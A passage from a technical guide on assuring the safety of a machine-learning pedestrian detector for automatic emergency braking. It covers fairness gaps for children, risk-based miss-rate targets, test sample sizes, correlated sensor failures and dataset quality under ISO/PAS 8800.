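For each candidate characteristic, the team can ask whether a shortfall would increase the likelihood of either of the detector's two hazards, a missed pedestrian or unnecessary braking. It can also ask whether to measure the characteristic on the component, the AI system or the whole car.

Functional correctness passes the first test because a shortfall in it is one of the two hazards. Robustness and generalisation qualify because the ODD includes night, rain and towns that the training images do not show. Time behaviour qualifies because a correct detection that arrives too late is no more useful than a miss. The detector also needs trustworthy confidence scores, because the braking decision depends on them, and it should recognise unfamiliar inputs, such as snow.

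Reproducibility, monitorability and explainability do not prevent collisions by themselves, but they make the other evidence possible. Reproducibility matters at every update because, if two training runs on the same data produce detectors of very different quality, test results for one are weak evidence about the other. Monitorability lets the manufacturer notice when performance declines in service. Explainability can help engineers find out why the detector missed someone, but an explanation of a single image does not show how often such misses occur, so it should not replace a measured error rate.

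User controllability, transparency towards the driver and fail-safe behaviour are properties of the whole car. A driver has little chance to compensate if the system misses a pedestrian, because there are only 1.3 seconds between the pedestrian's first step and the latest moment to brake. Drivers may have more influence over unnecessary braking if the car lets them cancel it, but only tests with people in a vehicle or a simulator can show whether they cancel it in time.

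Other entries on the ISO/IEC list, such as user engagement and installability, barely affect either hazard. The team can drop them from the safety evaluation, though the carmaker may have other reasons to measure them.

### Conflicts between characteristics

Improving robustness can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on pictures slightly altered to mislead it. Accuracy under a strong attack of this kind rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. The pictures were small and the alterations deliberate, so the trade-off for a road camera in rain could be very different. A team should therefore report both figures for every candidate model, and weight them by how often each condition occurs and how severe failures in that condition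 are.

Redundancy adds delay. If, for example, one network takes 30 of the 50 milliseconds between frames, running a second, equally slow network after it on the same chip would bring the total to 60, and the detector would fall behind the camera. Each additional frame that the persistence check requires also delays braking by 50 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 0.7 metres.

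The second network may not help. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that models with similar weaknesses provide no redundancy, and two networks trained on the same images could easily miss the same person in reflective clothing. How the car combines their results also matters. If it brakes when either network reports a pedestrian, it will miss fewer people but brake unnecessarily more often. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect.

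Accuracy can also conflict with computing limits, since the most accurate model may need too much computation to run, as ISO/IEC notes. The limit on processing time should therefore apply from the first comparison of candidate models.

### Fairness as a safety property

Participants in Lewis and colleagues' survey disagreed about whether testing fairness is important. For many products, fairness is mainly an ethical or legal issue. For a pedestrian detector, it is a safety property, because cars are more likely to hit people from a group that the detector misses more often.

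The evidence is strongest for children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) examined the 24 top-performing methods on a well-known benchmark and found that all of them missed children more often than adults. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 street images and reported detection accuracy 19.67% higher for adults than for children.

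Findings on skin tone are less consistent. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that detectors were roughly five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin, and that neither the time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the gap. Li and colleagues at first reported a difference of 7.52%, which grew in images with low brightness or contrast. The main findings of their revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, no longer include a gap for skin tone. They still include the gap for children, now 20.14% in the proportion undetected, along with significant gender bias at night. The estimates for skin tone were less certain from the outset because the images had only 3,513 labels for skin tone, compared with 20,115 for age.

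All of these studies tested research models on single images. A production system processes many frames of each pedestrian and may also have radar, so the percentages do not predict how often real cars fail to brake. They are still a good reason to test detection of children separately in every release, and to compare detection across skin tones with enough encounters at night to reveal any difference.

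Part of the gap for children may come from their size. At the same distance, a 1.1-metre child appears about 63% as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult. An assessor of a braking system shouldn't correct for this, as some analysts would before calling the detector biased, because the child is in the same danger whatever the cause. The cause does affect the remedy, which could be a sharper camera instead of more training images of children.

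An overall average can hide a gap in performance between groups. Suppose a test of the pedestrian detector contains 900 encounters with adults, of which it misses nine, and 100 with children, of which it misses six. The overall miss rate is 1.5%, close to the 1% rate for adults, but the rate for children is 6%. ISO/IEC recommends testing on datasets with known cohorts, which here means labelling age in the test data before the results come in.

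Abbaspour and colleagues apply fairness to driving conditions instead of people. In their example, accuracy may not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between dry and wet roads. The same kind of requirement would work for groups of pedestrians, but a team could meet it by making the detector worse for adults. Each group therefore needs its own maximum miss rate, with the permitted difference as an additional check.

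### Characteristics, metrics and lifecycle steps

| Characteristic | Question for the pedestrian detector | Metric | Lifecycle step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Does it find pedestrians in the car's path, and does the car brake only for them? | Share of encounters missed; unnecessary braking events per hour of driving | Testing, integration |
| Robustness | How much worse does it get at night, in rain or with a dirty lens? | Miss rate in each condition, and the change from clear daylight | Testing |
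| Generalisation | Does it work in towns that the training data did not include? | Miss rate on data from places kept out of development | Testing |
| Trustworthy confidence scores | Are detections with a score of 0.9 correct nine times out of ten? | Gap between confidence and the observed share of correct detections | Testing |
| Recognition of unfamiliar inputs | Does it notice snow or dense fog? | Share of such images flagged, and share of normal images flagged by mistake | Testing, operation |
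| Time behaviour | Does each result arrive before the next frame? | Longest processing time on the car's hardware | Integration |
| Fairness | Does it miss children, or any other group, more often? | Miss rate for each group, and the largest difference between groups | Data, testing |
| Fault tolerance | What happens if the camera or the chip fails? | Share of injected faults that the car detects and handles safely | Integration |
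| User controllability | Can the driver cancel unnecessary braking in time? | Share of drivers who succeed in a trial, and the time they need | Integration |
| Transparency | Does the driver know when the function may not work? | Share of drivers who can name its main limits | Integration, release |
| Reproducibility | Does retraining on the same data give an equally good detector? | Spread of miss rates over repeated training runs | Training, update |
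| Monitorability | Would the manufacturer notice a decline in service? | Share of braking events with enough recorded data to judge them | Operation |

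## Setting numerical targets and the evidence needed to meet them

Each metric for the pedestrian detector needs a limit, such as the largest share of encounters it may miss. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no such limits, so the team has to derive them from the risk the whole car is allowed to pose. The team starts with an acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding how much risk is tolerable. It then works out how often the dangerous situation arises, how often the function may fail in it, and what share of those failures each component may cause.

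### Acceptance criteria

Abbaspour and colleagues name four principles behind the acceptance criteria that companies use with ISO 21448:

- Positive risk balance: the function must prevent more harm than it causes.
- GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"): a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.
- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"): the manufacturer reduces the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.
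- MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality"): the added risk of death must stay well below the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

BMW chose positive risk balance for its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The system's injury rate, multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1, must stay below the human rate in the same conditions. This rule applies separately to injuries of any severity, to severe or fatal injuries, and to deaths. In the paper's invented example, human drivers cause 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With a safety factor of 2, the system would have to stay below half that rate, or about one severe or fatal injury in 13 million hours.

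The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car can beat it and still hit someone whom an attentive driver would have avoided. Regulators have therefore chosen a stricter comparison in the UN rules of June 2026, which require an automated driving system to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The January draft specified a "competent and careful" driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) has since circulated the text as a draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185.

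Manufacturers largely have to work out for themselves what such a driver would achieve. In March 2026 a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. In May the UK proposed amending GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) so that manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver level. The amendment would let them use either a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach.

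Functional safety standards tend to use absolute rates. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four integrity levels, and the strictest allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) principle also leads to an absolute rate. Werling and colleagues start from a natural death rate of 2 in 10,000 per year and take one twentieth of it. For a car driven 400 hours a year, this comes to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

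An absolute rate is simple to state, but it doesn't reflect how well people drive in the same place. Werling and colleagues make this objection to ISO 26262, whose risk table implies a fixed criterion. The resulting integrity level can be too lax for a positive risk balance where human drivers seldom crash, and needlessly strict where they crash often.

A positive risk balance would be too weak a target for the pedestrian detector on its own, so the team also needs an explicit limit on misses. Unnecessary braking creates a new danger, but a miss leaves the pedestrian no worse off than if the car lacked the function, unless the driver has come to rely on it. A detector that missed half of all pedestrians could therefore pass if it seldom braked without cause.

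### From a risk budget to a permitted error rate

For a hazard that arises in short-lived situations, Werling and colleagues calculate the injury rate as a product:

injury rate = rate of the situation × probability of the hazardous behaviour × probability of a collision × probability of injury

Engineers assign the hazard a share of the total acceptable risk and solve for the maximum probability of the hazardous behaviour. In the framework's main example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane, which happens once in 50 hours of driving. If the automated car doesn't react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause 0.002 deaths per hour. If the hazard's share of the risk is one death per billion hours, the car may fail to react in at most 5 in 10 million such situations.

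Some hazards add so little risk that they need no requirement. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree will fall between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacted, the risk of severe injury would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a small part of the total, so they accept it. For other hazards, the permitted failure rate may be far lower than the sensors can achieve. In that case, they advise changing the product, for instance by leaving out automatic lane changes.

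The pedestrian detector's figures are also illustrative. Suppose the carmaker accepts at most one harmful miss per 10 million km, and that once per 100,000 km the car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes by itself. The car then has 100 of these braking encounters in 10 million km and may miss one, so the permitted miss probability is 1% per encounter.

This result depends on the exposure estimate. If encounters actually occur once per 50,000 km, the permitted probability halves to 0.5%, and a detector that only just met the old target would cause twice as many harmful misses as the carmaker accepts. The team should therefore record where the estimate came from, such as fleet data or accident statistics, and which roads and hours it covers.

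The 1% applies to the whole chain from camera to brakes. The team might allow the ML component 0.8%, and the persistence check and the braking hardware 0.1% each. The ML component gets the largest share because engineers can make the other parts far more reliable. Adding the shares is safe even if the failures are related, because the probability that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. The team can revise the split later, much as Werling and colleagues move risk between their budgets for different hazards as measurements come in.

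### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian with probability p in each encounter. If the encounters are independent, the probability that it detects every pedestrian in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the miss probability is below the limit, the team must make the test long enough that a detector exactly at the limit would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

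(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of encounters:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a limit p of 1%, the team calculates n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so it needs 299 encounters without a miss. At this confidence level, n is roughly 3/p when p is small. If the team allows some misses, it adds up the probabilities of every permitted number of misses, assuming a miss rate of p, and finds the smallest n for which the total is at most 5%.

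| Permitted miss probability | Encounters needed with no misses | Encounters needed with three misses | Road driving needed to meet the no-miss number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 775 | about 30 million km |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 7,750 | about 300 million km |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 77,500 | about 3 billion km |

The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20, which is different from a 95% probability that this detector is good enough. If the team tests the ML component alone against its 0.8% share, it needs 373 encounters without a miss.

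The shortest test, 299 encounters with no misses permitted, often rejects good detectors. A detector with a true miss probability of 0.2%, a fifth of the permitted maximum, would pass only 55% of the time. With 775 encounters and three permitted misses, it would pass about 93% of the time. The team must choose between these plans before testing starts. If it extends the shorter test whenever a miss occurs, the detector gets several chances to pass, and the real confidence drops below 95%. If the team retrains the model to correct a miss, it must restart the count.

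Unnecessary braking can happen at any moment, so its limit is a rate per kilometre. If the true rate is r, the probability of no event in d kilometres is e^(−rd), which falls to 5% when rd is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets a limit of one event per million km therefore requires about 3 million km without an event. At an average of 30 km/h that is 100,000 hours, which 50 test cars could drive in a year of ordinary working days.

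### The limits of proof by mileage

It would take the same 50 cars about ten years of driving to meet 299 pedestrians in real danger, and test drivers would be ethically obliged to intervene in those encounters. Injuries and deaths are rarer still. In Werling and colleagues' example, human drivers cause ten deaths in a billion hours of driving. An automated fleet would have to drive about 300 million hours without causing a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. That would take a thousand cars, running day and night, 34 years.

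*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) examines how much driving it would take to demonstrate that automated vehicles are safe. Werling and colleagues cite it and call the problem the "approval trap": a manufacturer would need a large fleet and many years of testing before it could justify releasing the cars. Every retrained model would also need fresh evidence. Crash rates after release can add to the evidence, but they come too late for the release decision.

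Teams can make up for the shortage of dangerous encounters by staging them with dummies on a test track. Werling and colleagues recommend recording the sensor data so that teams can run each new software version on it without repeating the experiment. As with any test set, the recordings used for validation must stay out of development, so Werling and colleagues advise restricting developers' access to them.

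### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, so the result of one does not help predict the next. Frames from the same encounter are not independent, and separate encounters can be related too. Suppose the team stages 300 encounters in 30 sessions of ten, and each session uses one street, one dummy and one kind of weather. If results within a session have a correlation of 0.3, the standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The test is then equivalent to about 81 independent encounters, and even with no misses it supports a limit of only about 3.6%.

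The sample must also resemble the encounters the car will have in use. Suppose the detector misses 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 3% at night. If a tenth of the test encounters are at night, the expected miss rate is 0.48%, which is within the limit. If half of the real encounters are at night, the rate on the road is 1.6%. More tests in the same proportions would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. The team can correct the average by weighting each condition by its real frequency. A separate 1% limit for night would be better, but it would require 299 test encounters at night.

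Even a representative sample can leave out a rare condition. Suppose people in reflective clothing make up one in 200 encounters and the detector misses all of them. There is a 22% chance that 299 random encounters would include nobody dressed that way. The detector could also meet its target of an overall miss rate below 1% while missing every road worker in reflective clothing. To find such cases, engineers have to ask what could confuse the detector and test for it deliberately.

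### How the BMW framework combines measurements

Werling and colleagues avoid much of the testing by measuring parts of the system separately and calculating the risk of the whole system. For each hazardous scenario, they define variables for what perception and control may get wrong, such as the distance at which a sensor first detects an obstacle. They then run track experiments to find which conditions affect these variables.

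Varying one condition at a time can miss effects that appear when conditions are tested in combination. One demonstration used artificial data to test four conditions that might affect detection distance. Changing one condition at a time over 100 runs revealed two that mattered. Testing all 16 combinations six times each, for 96 runs, also revealed that the angle of the other vehicle mattered and that its effect depended on the car's own speed. If a robustness report varies only one condition at a time, an assessor should ask about combinations, such as rain at night.

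A Bayesian network then links the conditions, sensor errors, collision speed and injuries by specifying which quantities depend on which others and with what probabilities. A computer draws random cases from the network and averages the probability of injury across them. For the partly blocked lane, 100,000 cases gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the budget for all scenarios combined.

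A sensitivity analysis, which traces the risk to its sources, showed that the car's own speed contributed most. Werling and colleagues therefore limited how much faster the car may travel than the traffic in the next lane. They rejected the option of reacting to briefer detections, which would have saved time but caused more false braking. A team looking only at detection scores would probably have kept working on the sensors.

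Failure probabilities in the framework are Bayesian averages, calculated as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2). With no misses in 299 encounters, the average is 0.33%, whereas the earlier formula gives an upper limit of 1%. Both figures are correct, but the average suits calculations of expected risk. A team that used it to claim a miss probability of 1% would need only 98 encounters without a miss, rather than 299. Assessors should check which figure a supplier is quoting.

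Werling and colleagues chose their numbers for clarity and publish no measured risk for the BMW car. The framework supported a system with regulatory approval. This is good evidence that a manufacturer can apply the framework, but weaker evidence that the resulting risk estimates are accurate.

### Redundant sensors and correlated errors

The framework saves the most test data when sensors are redundant. In one example, a camera, a radar and a lidar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively, so their Bayesian average miss rates are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the combined system would take about 100,000 encounters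 without a failure, 100 times as many.

The saving shrinks quickly if the sensors tend to fail together. Take a simpler design with two sensors that each miss 1% of pedestrians, in which the car brakes if either reports one. Suppose some share of each sensor's misses has a common cause that affects both, while the rest are independent:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Probability that both sensors miss | Improvement over one sensor |
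|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.02% | 50 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 2 times |

Such causes are easy to find. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background. Rain shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery, so the car brakes later and needs more room to stop.

A test long enough to measure each sensor's failure rate may be far too short to reveal a common cause of failure. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 blinds all three sensors in the BMW example. The combined failure probability rises about tenfold, to 11 in 100,000, but the 1,000 test encounters have a 90% chance of including no such case. Ruling out common failures at a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 encounters, and redundancy was supposed to make a test of that length unnecessary.

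To reduce this danger, Werling and colleagues use sensors that work on different physical principles, train the three channels on separate datasets, and include known common influences, such as rain, in the Bayesian network. They also measure each sensor within a specific scenario, so the figures for a stationary obstacle already reflect how hard it is to detect. These measures make the independence assumption more plausible. But Werling and colleagues admit that the strength of any remaining dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures, so the hundredfold saving still depends partly on engineering judgement. A team that claims this saving should at least stage encounters in the conditions most likely to defeat all the sensors, and count how often they fail together.

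### The missing step in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 starts after most of this work is done. Werling and colleagues criticise it for assuming that engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the vehicle's acceptance criterion, such as injuries per hour, into error rates and other targets for the AI component. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown for automated driving, but they find it vague about the method. ISO/PAS 8800 does appear to address the later step of setting targets within the AI system, since its contents list includes sections on restricting output errors and designing thresholds.

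Werling and colleagues limit this criticism to level 3 and above. In driver assistance, they argue, the driver can handle most moderate failures, so the acceptable failure rate is high enough to test on the road. Their example is a lane-keeping function that may fail once in 1,000 hours. The argument applies poorly to emergency braking, which acts only when the driver has not. The pedestrian detector therefore needs the same kind of breakdown, even though emergency braking is not automated driving.

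### Whether component error rates can be trusted

Some researchers doubt that a safety argument can rely so heavily on a component's error rate. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) defines a component as acceptably safe if it meets its requirements with high enough probability over all the inputs it will encounter in use. Nobody fully knows how often each input will occur in open traffic, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road, and the size of the difference is unknown.

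Burton and Herd separate four levels of uncertainty: randomness in the world, statistical confidence in a measurement, the completeness of the evidence, and knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work. The calculation that gives 299 encounters deals only with the first two. A team can get a very narrow confidence interval from tests on pedestrians who don't represent those the car will meet. Part of the problem is again that nobody can fully define a pedestrian. Their remedies include requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, restricting where it operates, and continuing to collect observations after release.

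In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) say that researchers are still working on good safety metrics for the whole vehicle, and that turning these into pass/fail criteria for its parts "remains challenging", whether or not the parts use AI. They recommend starting with the behaviour the car must show. In their example, a pedestrian is about to step out between parked cars. They find that nobody specified how the car should treat areas it cannot see into, so they add one requirement for its behaviour and another for training data with labelled hidden areas. An error rate measured on visible pedestrians would not have revealed the omission.

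Burton and Herd, like Nolte and colleagues, object to treating error rates as sufficient, but not to using them. Burton and Herd expect any safety argument for machine learning to need statistics on residual failures, and *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) makes the same point. Nolte and colleagues present their behavioural requirements as a starting point for deriving component metrics.

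Supporters of numerical targets reply that the alternative is often less transparent. Werling and colleagues find that even approximate calculations lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative ratings. A sensitivity analysis can also show which uncertain assumptions affect the result enough to justify collecting more data. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) likewise breaks system targets down into numerical requirements for components and proposes to keep estimating the key parameters during operation.

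The critics are right about what the numbers leave out, and BMW's own framework supports them. Werling and colleagues calculate the risk from imperfect perception but leave programming errors to the development methods in ISO 26262, because engineers have no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. The case for setting targets is still strong, because without the 1% limit the team could not say how many encounters to test or when a detector had failed. The record for each target should therefore explain why its exposure estimate, its sample and any claim of independence can be trusted, and state which observations in service would prove them wrong.

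## Evaluating the training and test data

Training and test data need equally careful checks. A run of 299 encounters without a miss supports the 1% limit only if the test data are sound. If annotators overlooked the pedestrians who are hardest to see, or if the test streets also appear in the training images, the measured miss rate will be lower than the rate on the road.

### The dataset as part of the specification

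Engineers have no complete definition of a pedestrian, so they define the word largely through labelled examples. KITTI, a collection of German street scenes from 2011 that researchers still use, has separate classes for pedestrians, seated people and cyclists. A detector trained on the pedestrian labels alone would learn to treat a seated person as background. This may suit a research benchmark, but a car should also brake for someone sitting in the road after a fall. A reviewer may find the choice to label seated people separately only in the labelling instructions.

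An AI system passes or fails based on how it performs on the test data. If the data leave out a group, such as wheelchair users, the system's performance on that group does not affect the result.

*Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022) reports interviews with ten experts about how to specify data, using automatic emergency braking as the use case. The experts lacked metrics for the right variety of data and guidelines for selecting it. ISO/PAS 8800, published two years later, at least supplies a process.

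### The ISO/PAS 8800 dataset lifecycle

The reference lifecycle that ISO sets out for datasets has seven activities. For the pedestrian detector, they could look like this:

| Activity | What the team produces | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | A list of possible weaknesses in the data, with causes and effects | Could too few night images lead to a missed pedestrian? |
| Requirements | A dataset requirements specification | Can someone test each requirement and trace it to an AI safety requirement? |
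| Design | A plan for sources, cameras, labels and the split into training and test data | Will the plan supply enough encounters in each condition? |
| Implementation | The collected, cleaned and labelled data | Do annotators follow the instructions? |
| Verification | A report that compares the data with each requirement | Are the counts, labels and splits as specified? |
| Validation | Evidence that the dataset suits its purpose | Do the data include the situations that matter on the road? |
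| Maintenance | New versions, with a record of changes | Have the roads, the camera or the requirements changed? |

Teams repeat the safety analysis on the requirements, the design and the finished data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) describes four methods for this analysis. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset, which might bring to mind missing night scenes, too few children or bounding boxes around shadows. Fault tree analysis traces a hazard back to its causes in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how a failure in one labelling or processing step could lead to harm. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe interactions, such as a supplier changing the camera without telling the data team.

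The standard also lists nine properties for teams to consider: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence concerns the separation of training and test data, and temporality concerns how data ages.

Abbaspour and colleagues give sample requirements with pass/fail tests, but a poor dataset could meet all of them. One requirement is at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data. In the running example, an encounter lasts about 26 frames, so 2,200 frames would cover only about 85 encounters. Another requirement is at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated correctly fails, but 10,000 carelessly annotated images would pass.

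The requirement for pedestrians allows at most 70% of the person to be hidden, so a sample at 70.0% passes and one at 70.1% fails. No annotator can judge that difference, and the limit would exclude a child just emerging from between parked cars. A better requirement for the detector would count encounters, set a maximum label error rate, and exclude hidden pedestrians only where the AI safety requirements do.

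A dataset can meet every written requirement and still be unsuitable, so validation is a separate step. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a camera system that mistakes shadows for obstacles. Engineers who know about this weakness would add images with hard shadows even if no requirement mentions them.

Public datasets rarely come with the evidence a safety argument needs. Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed the documentation of KITTI and two newer driving datasets, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. They found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. For independence, they found partial evidence for KITTI and none for the other two.

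### Measures of data quality

ISO/IEC 5259-2, a 2024 standard on data quality measures for machine learning, covers general characteristics such as accuracy, completeness and currentness. It adds others that matter particularly for machine learning, including balance, diversity, representativeness, similarity and timeliness. It applies to all industries, so a car project has to choose its own measures and limits.

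*DQM* (Chaouche, Randon and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library of data quality metrics that teams can use instead of programming every measure themselves. A French research programme has used it on autonomous-driving data. The library's inherent metrics need only the dataset, while its model-dependent metrics also use a model's outputs, for example to measure the gap between two datasets.

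The main measures are simple to calculate. All results in this table are illustrative:

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ODD coverage | Pairs of conditions with at least one encounter ÷ all pairs | 90 of 95 pairs: 95% |
| Representativeness | Half the sum of the differences between each condition's share of the data and its share on the road | Night is 10% of the data but 50% on the road: distance 0.4 |
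| Label error rate | Pedestrians with a missing or wrong label ÷ pedestrians checked | 20 of 1,000: 2% |
| Annotator agreement | (Observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | (0.96 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.78 |
| Completeness | Required entries present ÷ entries required | Light level recorded for 9,500 of 10,000 images: 95% |
| Duplication | Images with a near-copy in the same set ÷ all images | 600 of 10,000: 6% |
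| Leakage | Test encounters from places in the training data ÷ all test encounters | 12 of 300: 4% |
| Timeliness | Time from an event on the road to its labelled images | Median of 40 days |

In the agreement example, two annotators each label 100 of 1,000 image crops as pedestrians. They agree on 80 of those and on 880 crops without a pedestrian, for a total agreement of 96%. But two people who each picked 100 crops at random would agree on 82% on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is 0.78, a less favorable result than 96%.

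Duplicates make a dataset look larger than it is. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light records 600 almost identical frames.

ISO/IEC 5259-2 distinguishes timeliness, the delay before data become available, from currentness, the age of the data. A team should track both. The age of KITTI matters, for example, because the dataset predates rental e-scooters, so a detector trained on it alone gets no examples of people riding them.

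Improving a dataset's coverage can make it less representative, so the *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022), from the Japanese research institute AIST, has separate checks for coverage and uniformity. Training data should often contain a higher proportion of rare cases than occurs on the road. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), BSI's worked example for a road-sign detector, requires equal numbers of every sign in the development data but not in the verification data.

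### Combinations of driving conditions

Suppose the team describes each encounter by four light levels, five weather types (clear, overcast, drizzle, steady rain and heavy rain), three distances and four levels of occlusion, meaning how much of the pedestrian is hidden. That gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations. A more modest goal is to cover every pair of values, such as an unlit night with heavy rain:

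(4×5) + (4×3) + (4×4) + (5×3) + (5×4) + (3×4) = 95 pairs

Covering all 95 pairs takes at least 20 scenarios, because there are 20 pairs of light and weather conditions and each scenario covers only one of them. Twenty scenarios are enough if the team arranges the distances and occlusion levels to cover the remaining pairs. Staging 299 encounters in each of the 240 combinations would require 71,760 in total.

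Twenty single encounters are far too few to measure a miss rate, but 71,760 are too many to stage, so the team could stage each of the 20 scenarios 75 times, for 1,500 encounters. Each weather type then occurs in 300 encounters, and each light level, distance and occlusion level in at least 375. If the detector misses nobody, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% for any one of these conditions, averaged over the tested mix of the others. To make the same claim with up to three misses per condition, the team would need 194 repetitions per scenario, or 3,880 encounters. The repetitions also need different streets, dummies and days, or they will not be independent.

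This plan is good at finding faults that depend on one or two conditions. If the detector misses one pedestrian in ten when heavy rain coincides with an unlit night, 75 encounters with that pair will almost certainly include a miss. The plan is less reliable for weaker effects, since 75 encounters without a miss only support an upper limit of about 3.9% on the miss rate for a single scenario.

The 20 scenarios can miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine. Suppose the detector fails only when a mostly hidden pedestrian appears in heavy rain on an unlit night. The scenarios include heavy rain on an unlit night once, with one of the four occlusion levels, so they have a one-in-four chance of including this case. They cover at most 80 of the 248 possible three-condition combinations. Engineers should therefore add combinations they suspect will cause failures. On the advice of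 domain experts, Hawkins adds verification images that combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs.

Covering pairs of labels also does not test relevant conditions that the labels omit. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) measured the coverage of a test set for a model that finds railway tracks in images. The set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, but the weather labels did not include fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the model's score for overlap with the true track fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. In a second experiment, artificial snow raised the miss rate of a stop-sign recogniser from 3.33% to 32.6%. Sahu and Carlan also point out that one image is enough to count a condition as covered.

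At the other extreme, a team can require more combinations than it has images. Hawkins requires data for "each viable combination" of six features, including rain, fog and glare, which have 1,728 possible combinations of levels. Covering all of them for each of the 43 classes of sign would take at least 74,304 images, but the dataset has only about 52,000. Unless most combinations are impossible on real roads, it would be more realistic to require every pair of levels, plus a list of combinations that engineers consider dangerous.

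### Label errors in driving datasets

*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, 2024) simulates four kinds of label error: missing labels, wrong classes, misplaced boxes, and labels where there is no object. Missing labels are especially harmful in test data, because testers cannot count a miss if nobody labelled the pedestrian. Suppose the test images show 1,000 pedestrians, and annotators overlooked 100 who were far away or partly hidden. If the detector misses nine of the 900 labelled pedestrians and 30 of the 100 unlabelled ones, the team will report a miss rate of 1% when the true rate is 3.9%.

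Label errors on this scale occur in practice. For *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had people relabel the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Counting only people at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" regions, they found 228 pedestrians without a label and 156 with a badly placed box. They considered a box badly placed if its intersection over union (IoU) with the new box, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, was below 0.5. Even counting only clear cases, they found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.

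A larger study by Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, covers all object classes in KITTI and in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. The percentages are relative to the number of original labels:

| Dataset and objects counted | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
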